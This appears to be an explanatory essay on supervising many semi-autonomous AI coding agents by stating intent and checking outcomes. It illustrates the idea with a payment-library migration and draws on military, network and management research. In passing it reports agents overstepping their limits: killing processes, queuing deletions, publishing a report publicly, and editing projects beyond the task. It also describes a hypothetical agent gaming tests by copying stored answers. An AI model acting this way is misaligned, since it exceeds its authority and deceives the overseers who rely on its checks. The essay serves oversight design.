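# Overseeing many semi-autonomous agents by checking outcomes against intent

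## What oversight by outcomes is and what it replaces

Oversight by outcomes is a way of supervising delegated work. The supervisor, who is answerable for what the agents do, states the intent in advance, which consists of the work's purpose, the result it should produce and the limits on what the agents may do to achieve it. The agents choose their own methods, and the supervisor compares what they produce with the intent. Armies and companies have long tried to manage people roughly like this. It now matters for software too, because one person can run a dozen AI agents at once, and together they take far more steps than that person could read.

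An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, with tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. A semi-autonomous agent chooses its own steps toward a goal that someone else has set, while a person can still stop or redirect it. Robots can also be semi-autonomous agents, and much of the theory comes from robotics. A supervisor who delegates to such an agent hands over both the task and the choice of method, but remains responsible for the result.

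### Three ways to oversee one task

An engineer might give a coding agent a small job, such as moving a company's subscription billing service to a new payment library (a package of ready-made code for taking payments). The agent would have to read the existing code, rewrite the parts that call the old library, run some tests and submit the change.

Under action approval, the agent waits for an engineer's permission before each step, such as opening a configuration file or running a command. The advantage is that no harmful step can go ahead unless the engineer approves it. But the engineer has to be present throughout and judge commands one at a time, often without knowing what a given command is for.

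The engineer could instead let the agent run, follow its work on the screen and interrupt when something looks wrong. This saves the clicking but takes almost as much attention, and it protects the service only if the engineer notices a problem in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or step in after the change that mattered.

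With an outcome check, the engineer does most of the work before the agent starts and after it finishes. The engineer writes down that the service must charge the same amounts as before and never charge anyone twice, and that card data must stay inside the payment system. The agent then works alone. Afterwards, the engineer runs the old and new versions on the same test orders and compares the charges. The engineer can also check an intermediate result this way, such as a draft of the change before it goes live. But a check finds only what someone designed it to find, so the final comparison could look perfect even if the agent had tested its work by charging real customers' cards.

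In practice, supervision usually mixes these approaches. An engineer who relies on outcome checks for the code may still want to approve the one command that transfers real money.

### Supervisory control and levels of autonomy

The standard theory of this kind of work grew out of undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Steering every movement of an arm by hand was slow and clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked unaided. The compromise was to give the arm a computer that could handle short stretches of work by itself. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and started a stored program. The computer turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated these steps until the nut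 came free, then returned control to the operator. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies Sheridan's framework to developers and their coding agents, describes five stages. The supervisor plans the goals, constraints and strategy, teaches the system by turning the plan into instructions, monitors the execution, intervenes when the instructions need revision or the system needs direct control, and learns from the result. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when an engineer rewords an instruction halfway through a job. A longer loop runs from intervening through learning to planning, as when the engineer changes how the next job is set up. A version published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes a sixth function, diagnosing a problem,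 between monitoring and intervening. That seems a useful addition for software agents, since a failed test shows that something is wrong but often little about what.

Sheridan's supervisor still watches the work as it happens. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a different approach from the management writer Peter Drucker, in which a manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work while it is under way and assesses performance afterwards. Oversight by outcomes is closer to Drucker's approach, but it keeps Sheridan's idea that the supervisor can step in at any time.

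How much an agent does without its user depends partly on its design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

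| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Drives the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

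Although the user at level 4 is called an "approver", they sign off only on actions marked as consequential rather than on every action. Agents under outcome checks mostly belong at levels 3 and 4. The user of a level 5 agent cannot change its course except by shutting it off, so they could learn from an outcome check that the work had gone wrong but have no way to correct it.

### The military precedent

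Mission command set the pattern of giving the aim and leaving the method open. Historian Jonathan Boff's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command* defines it as a commander giving a subordinate a mission, explaining the intent behind it and letting the subordinate decide how to carry it out. Explaining the intent matters because plans fail. If a subordinate is ordered to hold a bridge and the enemy crosses elsewhere, the subordinate can respond usefully only if they know that the aim was to delay the crossing.

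Armies usually trace the idea to the Prussian and later German practice called *Auftragstaktik*. David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces it to a Prussian cabinet order of 1858, which warned generals that premature intervention kept their subordinates from learning independence. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, relatively young officers acted on their own initiative and several times made up for their superiors' mistakes. Opponents argued that a modern infantry attack was too complex to leave to individual choice and asked for binding standard procedures. The field manual of 1888 favored independence, but the argument continued into the next century.

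Several historians doubt that the German army practised what its manuals taught. Boff argues that above the level of companies and platoons, mission command in the army of 1914 to 1918 was a fiction, apart from a few months after August 1916. By the end of the war Erich Ludendorff, who ran the war effort from supreme headquarters, was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. For the Second World War, Stahel draws on Marco Sigg's study of three divisions, which found little independent action at the lower levels because radio and commanders who led from the front allowed superiors to direct their troops closely. Senior generals, by contrast, pursued plans of their own that contradicted the intent of their orders. Gross, in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army*, concludes that the system did not work quite as its admirers imagine, and Stahel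 rejects the idea that it ever had a golden age.

The history offers a model of delegation but rather weak evidence that the model works. Software also seems to differ from the military case. Independence was partly a remedy for bad communications, and it shrank when communications improved. An engineer can in principle see every command a coding agent runs, as it runs, but doesn't have the attention to read them all. Boff also observes that the German army pretended to delegate when it did not, so its officers were never sure where their authority ended and performed worse as a result. This observation applies more directly to software.

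### What users of coding agents do

The most detailed public figures on how people oversee agents come from Anthropic, an AI developer that sells a coding agent called Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analyses millions of interactions with its models. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from the public API, which customers use to build their own products, and there the researchers could see only single actions. They used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse the interactions, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, made many of the classifications.

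Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no manual permission for any action. Among those with around 750 sessions, over 40% did. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed.

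That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people finding the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions however they oversee the agent. The sample for both trends included only users who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. The figures cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, which Anthropic calls unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. They show a move from approving actions to watching and interrupting, but not how many errors the interruptions caught, and they give little information about how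 many users then checked results against a stated intent.

People seem to supply a larger share of the intent than of the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, held between October 2025 and April 2026, to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions. This is close to the division of labour mission command prescribes.

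Newer figures suggest that action approval had become weak even where people kept it switched on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because most commands are harmless and people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, but the gap is consistent with people judging plans better than individual commands. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic reviewer, a separate program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

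The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. It made the automatic reviewer the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, so the 20% and 40% from February describe a default that many users no longer have. Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming commands, but pointed out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer also takes over only the approval of actions and does not check outcomes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

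### Whether managing people is a good guide

If approving every step fails, the obvious alternative is to supervise agents the way organisations supervise staff. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that this will be enough. Its author had tried Claude Code, often could not tell why it wanted to run a command, and ended up giving blanket permission for many commands. But employers also delegate to people who may have aims of their own, and they limit the risk by giving each worker access only to what the job requires. They can apply this rule more strictly to agents, because every task can have its own copy of the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only the files it needs. If the result is poor, the supervisor deletes the copy and starts again. Good results then go through the safeguards that companies built for human programmers,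 such as automated tests, review by an experienced developer and release to 1% of users before the rest.

Anthropic's data from October to April provide a little evidence for this side. In sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic cautions that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, which its measure counts as evidence of success.

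The opposing case starts from speed. In a 2024 paper that Understanding AI quotes, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human verification or lose to competitors that did. Understanding AI answers that banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures because mistakes do more harm than delay, and that a month spent reviewing a factory's blueprint hardly matters when construction takes years. This is persuasive for factories but less so for software, where no physical work separates a proposal from its execution. Anthropic's August article describes a long-running session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automatic reviewer stopped the commands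 before they ran, whereas a manager checking an hour later would have been too late.

Using many copies of one model also makes oversight harder, because all of them could well make the same mistake. When twelve employees misunderstand an instruction, they will usually do so in different ways, and one of them may ask about it.

Agents are also opaque. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that management theory developed around human subordinates whose understanding a manager can check in conversation, and that Sheridan's framework assumed physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether a nut is off a bolt. An agent can say that it has understood a limit and then cross it. In another case from Anthropic's article, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, without first asking somebody as most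 employees probably would have. The automatic reviewer blocked that too.

A reader's comment under the Understanding AI article raises the most serious doubt about its argument, which is that sandboxes and human approval would fail against an agent that could break out or talk people into approving. The article's conclusion depends on its author's expectation that AI systems will not be that capable. The methods of ordinary management seem a sound starting point for agents that stay within their sandboxes, when people can test the results and undo the mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how long an agent can safely go unwatched.

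### Twelve agents and 400 services

In a larger version of the payment job, the company has 400 small services that use the old library, and one engineer supervises 12 coding agents that move them to the new one. Each agent takes one service at a time, or about 33 in total. An agent works acceptably for an average of 30 minutes before it needs attention (its neglect time), and each request for attention takes the engineer 5 minutes (its interaction time). Whether one engineer can supervise 12 agents at these rates is a separate calculation. Thirty minutes is a generous assumption by the standards of early 2026. The median Claude Code turn then lasted about 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that only one in a thousand ran longer than about 40 minutes.

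Action approval is impractical at this size. If moving one service takes 100 actions and the engineer needs 10 seconds to judge each, the whole migration would require 40,000 approvals, or about 111 hours of doing nothing else. Most of those approvals would come long after the fiftieth prompt, where Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty. Watching 12 agents at once is hardly more realistic. With outcome checks, the engineer writes the intent once for all 400 services and compares 400 results with it, which one person can at least plan for.

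The work mostly suits this approach. Each service should charge what it charged before, so its correct behaviour is known, and the engineer can restore the old code within minutes if a change turns out badly. But restoring the code does not refund a customer whom the new version has already charged twice.

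## Writing intent and limits that can be checked

The engineer's first instruction to the 12 agents might be "Move all services to the new payment library without customers noticing." Someone who had worked at the company for years could probably work from that. A coding agent usually starts a job knowing little about the company, so it would have to guess why the move is happening, when a service counts as finished, what it may touch, and which aim matters more when two conflict. The engineer can answer most of these questions beforehand in a page or less.

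### The parts of a usable statement

The purpose is the reason for the work. In the migration, the maker of the old library will soon stop fixing its security faults, and the company wants customers to keep paying as easily as they do now. An agent needs the reason because instructions are nearly always incomplete. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, give the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". Dropping the glass would literally follow the instruction, but a person would look for a table and ask only if there was no obvious safe place.

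The end state describes how things should be when the work is over. Here, all 400 services take payments through the new library, each charges the same amounts as before, and no code calls the old library. The end state should be a condition rather than an activity, because an agent could "work on improving the payment code" forever, and nobody could show that it had finished or failed.

Limits are things the agents may not do even when it would help. An agent in the migration may change files only in the folder of the service it is working on. It may not charge a real card or copy card data out of the payment system. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how people communicate intent, also includes "antigoals", meaning outcomes to avoid. One for the migration would be a working service that nobody at the company can maintain. Limits on the 12 agents' combined actions, such as how many services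 may change in the same hour, are a separate problem.

Agents also need priorities for when aims conflict. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) writes that research on intent has mostly covered what an operator wants done and rarely how they want it done. He represents the "how" as a ranked hierarchy of quality goals and a list of constraints. To test whether software could infer the ranking, he ran simulated missions with remotely piloted aircraft, introduced disturbances meant to shift the operators' priorities and asked the operators to rank the goals. An algorithm then estimated the rankings with accuracy he judged acceptable by a rule of thumb.

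The engineer can write the ranking down: correct charges first, then uninterrupted service, then the deadline, then tidy code. Under this ranking, an agent that can't move a service without ten minutes of downtime should miss the deadline and look for another way. But a ranking can go out of date. If criminals began exploiting a fault in the old library, moving quickly would be worth ten minutes of downtime. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a ground robot falls behind schedule while the need to watch a bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the importance of timeliness and let the agent revise its plan.

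Finally, the engineer has to decide when an agent should stop and ask. It should escalate if it can't reach the end state without crossing a limit, if the priorities don't settle a conflict, or if it finds something the engineer evidently didn't know about, such as a second, undocumented route by which a service charges customers. Every such condition takes some of the engineer's time. If one service in four leads to a question and each question takes 5 minutes to answer, the engineer will spend more than eight hours answering them.

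### Military and network versions of intent

Commanders' statements of intent don't always follow their armies' own advice. Lawrence Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reproduces one that a US brigade commander wrote for an exercise in California. It began with a purpose, to protect the rear of the corps and the build-up of friendly forces. It closed with an end state, in which the brigade had destroyed one enemy battalion, controlled two passes and was ready to defend against the regiments that followed. Most of the text in between told individual units where to go and how to fight. Shattuck objects that this left the units little freedom, because a unit that failed at one of the listed tasks would also have failed to meet the intent.

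At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked what his mission was. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, replied that if the battalion commander didn't get this part right, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thinks this was arguably clearer than the written statement. The battalion commander now knew what he had to achieve and who depended on it. Klein's collection of 97 intent statements suggests that they can be brief in practice too. Most had between 76 and 200 words, although the longest had 484.

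Network engineers use "intent" in a stricter sense. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, define it as a set of goals and outcomes that an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. The document, also known as RFC 9315, records the consensus of a research group and is not a formal internet standard. Giving a device a particular address is only a setting, so it doesn't count as intent. One example of intent is to keep a customer's traffic off a certain vendor's equipment, even if service gets worse. Another is to use the network as fully as possible at the expense of service quality, unless quality has fallen by 20% or more from its historical average. Both examples include a priority, and the second has a number that software can test.

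In an intent-based system, the operator first states a goal, and the software prompts for missing details and explains the trade-offs until the goal is precise enough to use. The software then translates the goal into settings for individual devices and applies them. Afterward, it keeps measuring the network's behavior and comparing it with the stored intent. Clemm and colleagues use the term "intent drift" for when a network that initially met the intent gradually stops doing so. The software corrects drift itself where it can and otherwise reports it to the operator, who may change the intent. Clemm and colleagues also recommend a way to return the network automatically to an earlier safe state.

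A commander's intent relies on the judgement of a subordinate who isn't constantly monitored, while network intent is checked continuously but its definition doesn't include the reason behind it. An operator might ban a vendor's equipment because of a security fault or a contract dispute. Unless the operator states which, the software has no basis for deciding whether to avoid equipment that the same vendor sells under another brand. The migration needs a stated reason, as in a commander's intent, to cover cases that nobody foresaw, and it needs measurable conditions because there are 400 results to compare. The engineer should also keep the checks running after release, since a later update to the new library could break a service that initially passed.

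### How often subordinates matched the intent

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, examined how often officers made the choices their commanders would have wanted. In each of four US Army battalions, the commander received an order to defend a sector and prepare a counterattack. He had a week to write his own order based on it, with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had another week to write their plans and brief them back to him.

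Next, the researchers wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its specific mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its mission fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described how he expected each of his company commanders to respond, and each company commander described what he would do. With 16 company commanders and two reports each, this produced 32 comparisons.

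The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In three others, the response was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Shattuck excludes these six, which leaves 11 matches, or 34%.

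Removing the coincidences seems right, but removing the other three is debatable, because mission command is supposed to allow different methods that serve the same aim. If those three count as matches, the figure is 44%. The sample was small, and the researchers chose situations in which the plan no longer applied, so none of these percentages describes ordinary work. The percentages are still low for trained officers who had spent a week on the order and who, according to Shattuck, had enough information in the intent statement to respond correctly.

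The company commanders who matched the intent worked out where the forces were, referred to the order and its intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Most of those who failed did not refer to the intent statement. Some waited for more information, and some stuck to their assigned mission when nearby events endangered the larger aim. Sometimes the two officers defined a term such as "delay" differently. How long they had worked together, from a week to 21 months, made no visible difference. The study shows that a commander may have little idea how others will apply what he wrote, though its results can't be used to predict how AI agents would score.

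### The read-back

In a read-back, the subordinate restates the task before starting and the supervisor corrects any misunderstanding. The US Army uses two versions. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the intent and their own tasks right after receiving the order. In a backbrief, they explain how they plan to carry out the order. The company commanders in the study had briefed back complete plans, and most still departed from the intent once those plans stopped applying. A read-back of the plan alone doesn't cover what to do at that point, when intent matters most.

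Shattuck turned the study into a training exercise that deals with this. An officer writes three to five situations in which the mission has become impossible or has succeeded early. The commander reasons aloud on video about what he would expect from each subordinate. The subordinates separately explain what they would do and why, and then everyone compares the recordings.

This would be quick to do with coding agents. The engineer could ask an agent to restate the purpose and limits, then ask what it would do if the new library had no equivalent for a discount that the old one supported, or if it finished early and noticed the same fault in a neighbouring service. The engineer should write down their own answers first, because it is easy to read a plausible answer and decide that one had meant the same thing. Any difference probably means the statement is missing a sentence. When all 12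 agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, questioning two or three should reveal most of the gaps.

However, a fluent restatement is weak evidence of what an agent will do. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns about explanations that an agent shapes to win approval. He proposes that an agent should state, for every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For example, an agent might say that it will keep the old service's retry timing unless the new library already retries. The engineer can test that by giving the agent a service where the library does. The proposal is sensible but has little evidence yet, because Lumbroso supports it mainly with episodes he reports from his own projects, which he presents as illustrations.

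### Six checks for the migration

The engineer can now turn "without customers noticing" into checks that software can run on every service.

1. The old and new versions process the same 1,000 recorded orders in a test environment, and every charge matches to the cent.
2. A test cuts the connection halfway through 100 payments so that the service has to try again, and no test card receives two charges.
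3. During a day of live use by 1% of customers, the share of failed payments stays within half a percentage point of the old version's.
4. A scan of the service's logs and files finds no card numbers.
5. The agent's change touches no file outside the service's folder.
6. No code in the service calls the old library.

The first three checks stand in for what a customer would notice, the fourth and fifth cover limits, and the last covers the rest of the end state. Each has a pass mark, so the engineer doesn't have to interpret 400 sets of results. Some of the marks are judgements. Half a percentage point reflects how many failed payments the engineer will tolerate, and someone who answers customer complaints might choose a smaller figure. An agent could also pass by cheating, for example by storing the right answers to the recorded orders, which matters when choosing between checking results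 and checking the work.

### A result that passes and still fails

Suppose an agent moves the company's largest subscription service to the new library, and it passes all six checks. Every customer pays the right amount once. But the library has a default setting for the company name that appears on bank statements, and the agent doesn't change it. Customers who used to see the name of their magazine now see the name of a parent company they have never heard of. Thousands of them assume somebody has stolen their card and ask their bank to reverse the charge.

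The agent has broken no written limit and has not cheated, yet customers have noticed. None of the checks could catch this departure from intent. The engineer can add a seventh check that compares the names on bank statements, but another service might then pass all seven and still send receipts in the wrong language or be unable to refund a payment made before the move.

A longer list of checks helps, but it can't fully capture a purpose like this one. Each check fixes only one property of the result. A payment has many properties that some customer might care about, and the engineer can list only those that come to mind. Checks are enough only for narrow tasks whose purpose is itself a short specification, and people rarely delegate such tasks to agents. To verify that a list of numbers has been sorted, for example, the engineer only has to check that the numbers are in order and that none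 have been added or removed.

A stated purpose guides the agent in cases the list of checks doesn't cover. Lumbroso argues that an agent given an order without its reason can't tell which departures from the wording serve the purpose. An agent working only from the six checks has no reason to look at bank statements, but if it knows that customers must not notice the move, it has at least a reason to compare everything they see. The engineer or an automatic reviewer can also use the purpose to reject a result that passed every check.

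Corrections can also include a purpose. When agents built a mobile app for Lumbroso and the text on one screen was too small, he asked for larger text and explained that people had to take in the screen at a glance. He could then hold later choices to the same principle. After the complaints about bank statements, the engineer could likewise add that customers must recognise everything the company sends them or their bank. That would cover receipts and refund notices without a separate line for each.

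An agent could use a purpose to justify doing too much. For example, it might decide that also repairing the neighbouring service would serve customers better. The limits should therefore hold whatever the agent concludes about the purpose, and an agent that believes a limit is defeating the purpose should stop and ask. A purpose also can't replace the checks, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a result serves it.

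### Actions that should still need approval

All of these checks find a problem after the agent has acted. That is acceptable if someone can undo the action and the harm in the meantime is small. The agent should wait for permission before taking other actions, and a few should be forbidden. In most cases, the choice depends on whether the engineer can reverse the action, how much harm it could do, and whether it exposes sensitive data. Exposing data is a kind of irreversible action, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

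| Action in the migration | Can the engineer undo it? | Possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the service's code and running tests in a sandbox | Yes, within minutes | Lost time | No approval |
| Adding an outside software package | Usually | Malicious code in a payment service | Automatic reviewer, with escalation if in doubt |
| Releasing the service to 1% of customers | The code, but not the effect of wrong charges | Some angry customers | Approval at first, later automatic |
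| Deleting old payment records | Only from a backup | Lost accounts | Always approval |
| Charging or refunding a real card | Not fully | Direct loss of money | Always approval |
| Reading stored card numbers or passwords | No | Theft | Never allowed |

Practitioners already draw similar lines. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only requests. Over 80% were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or its access had clear bounds. 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files. About 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give an agent administrator rights over the machine.

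One interview participant questioned every deletion, preferred to carry out any justified one personally, and kept backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues point out that two deletions can carry very different risks if only one is easy to undo. They suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how the user can undo the action.

Participants were less strict about the permission requests they received. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

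Writing rules in advance does not necessarily solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer and some wrote their own policies about consequences. These policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

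This evidence complicates the case for written limits. One plausible reading is that people often choose "ask" to avoid setting a rule, then say yes when the prompt arrives. The engineer should therefore settle as many cases as possible with "always" or "never" and save "ask" for decisions that depend on facts they don't have yet.

A prohibition that covers only one command leaves other routes open. For example, "do not open the password file" is weaker than "do nothing that requires a password". One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent's new approach respected the earlier refusals.

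### Widening autonomy as a record builds

If the engineer spends two minutes approving each service's release, the migration requires about 13 hours of approvals. This is far less than the 111 hours needed to approve every action, but the engineer still has to make the same decision 400 times. The engineer could approve the first releases individually and let later ones go ahead automatically once they pass the checks.

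How long a track record the engineer needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. If *n* releases have gone well and none has failed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, provided that later services resemble the earlier ones. After 60 clean releases, the bound is about 5%, and a 5% failure rate would mean about 17 failures among the remaining 340 services. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, which is three-quarters of the job. A 5% bound may be good enough for a release that reaches 1% of customers and that the engineer can quickly withdraw, but it is far too weak for an agent that issues refunds.

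An agent should earn autonomy separately for each type of action, since 60 good releases are poor evidence that it will handle deletions well. If the company replaces the underlying model, or the agent moves from simple services to complicated ones, its past record becomes much weaker evidence. After a serious failure, the company should require approval again until someone has found the cause.

Only decisions that a person examined belong in the record. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and should not count as a lasting preference. This is a problem for adaptive permission systems such as Hedwig, a research system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when an agent should consult them. If a tired developer clicks "allow" 200 times without reading the requests, such a system could learn to stop asking for approval.

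### What official documents ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting of researchers, AI developers and government bodies in May 2026. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so it is not binding. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The report calls for testing before deployment and continued assurance while agents are running. It also acknowledges that practice is less mature for systems of many agents, like the engineer's.

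Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it. The article does not require approval of every action or a written statement of intent, although people would probably need some account of what to expect in order to recognise unexpected behaviour.

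These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Moving software to a new payment library would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so the engineer's company would follow these standards only by choice.

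### Limits that agents do not keep

Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Better wording can fix this only if the model misunderstood the scope, not if it understood the scope and exceeded it.

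In ordinary use, an agent can also overstep the task without crossing any technical barrier. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

The engineer should therefore enforce limits through access wherever possible. If an agent's account can write only to one service's folder and has no key to the live card system, the agent can't easily cross those limits by mistake. The fifth check is then a backup, and it should use the record of changed files rather than the agent's own report of them. But access controls can't enforce every limit. For example, the code that sets the name on a bank statement may be in the same folder as the code the agent has to rewrite.

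## Choosing between checking results and checking the work

Access controls and the six checks still leave an agent room to cheat. Suppose two of the 12 agents hand in services that charge the right amount for all 1,000 recorded orders. One agent rewrote the payment code. The other found the file of correct charges in the test environment and copied the answers into its service, which will fail on the first order that isn't in the file. Their test results are identical, but a record of which files each agent opened would probably reveal the copying.

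A process check examines that record to see how an agent worked. An engineer who ran one on every task would be back to reading every action, so the engineer has to decide which tasks need one.

### The options for monitoring

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents the choice between checking results and checking the work as part of a proposed framework for handing tasks to AI agents. The three Google DeepMind researchers describe five ways monitoring can vary, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

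| What varies | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the final result | Follow intermediate states, resources used and methods |
| Observability | Infer progress from traces, such as changed files | Ask the agent for its status or receive a live stream of events |
| Transparency | See only what goes into the agent and what comes out | Inspect its reasoning, decision logic and memory |
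| Privacy | The agent reveals its data to the supervisor | The agent proves its result correct without revealing the data |
| Topology | Monitor only the agent that received the task | Use signed reports to cover agents further down the chain |

The "target" row covers the choice between outcome and process checks. Tomašev and colleagues consider process monitoring essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. The engineer can still keep this monitoring light by reading the version history of a service's folder, without asking the agent anything. The history shows which files an agent changed and when.

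Who reports to whom matters if an agent passes part of its job to another agent. An agent moving a service might start a second agent to write the tests, and the engineer would then see only the first agent's report on them. Unless the engineer also monitors the second agent, the check depends on how well the first agent checks other agents' work.

The two kinds of check take different effort and miss different problems. An outcome check takes the most effort before the agents start work. The engineer might spend two days collecting the recorded orders and building the comparison, but running it on the 400th service takes almost no extra effort. The check shows whether the charges match, but not how the agent got them to match.

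The system records agents' actions automatically, but reading the record takes time. At 100 actions per service and 10 seconds per action, one service takes about 17 minutes. The record can show that an agent opened a forbidden file or contacted an outside address. It is a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, because an agent that rounds a discount the wrong way may have run the same commands as one that rounds it correctly.

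The engineer can also read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This is the quickest way to find the agent's stated reason for an action, but that may not be the real reason.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose changing the task to make it easier to check. In their "contract-first decomposition", a supervisor keeps splitting a task until someone or something can verify each piece. For example, "Make refunds work" is hard to verify, so the engineer could split it into refunding a payment made before the move, refunding half an order, and refusing to refund the same order twice. Each piece has a clear test, but a service could pass all three tests and still not do what customers need.

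### When another check adds information

Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1970s. An employer (the "principal") wants a worker (the "agent") to make an effort but can see only the result, which also depends on luck. Paying by results encourages effort, but it exposes the worker to bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay in return. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, asked when the employer would benefit from observing something besides the result.

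The answer is the informativeness principle, which Holmström (2016) explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the worker did, given the result that the employer already sees. If *e* is the effort, *x* the result and *y* the additional signal, then *y* is worthless when

*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) · *h*(*y* | *x*)

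The left side is the probability of seeing that result and that signal together, given the effort. Effort appears on the right only in *g*, the probability of the result. So once the employer knows the result, the chance of any particular signal is the same however hard the worker tried.

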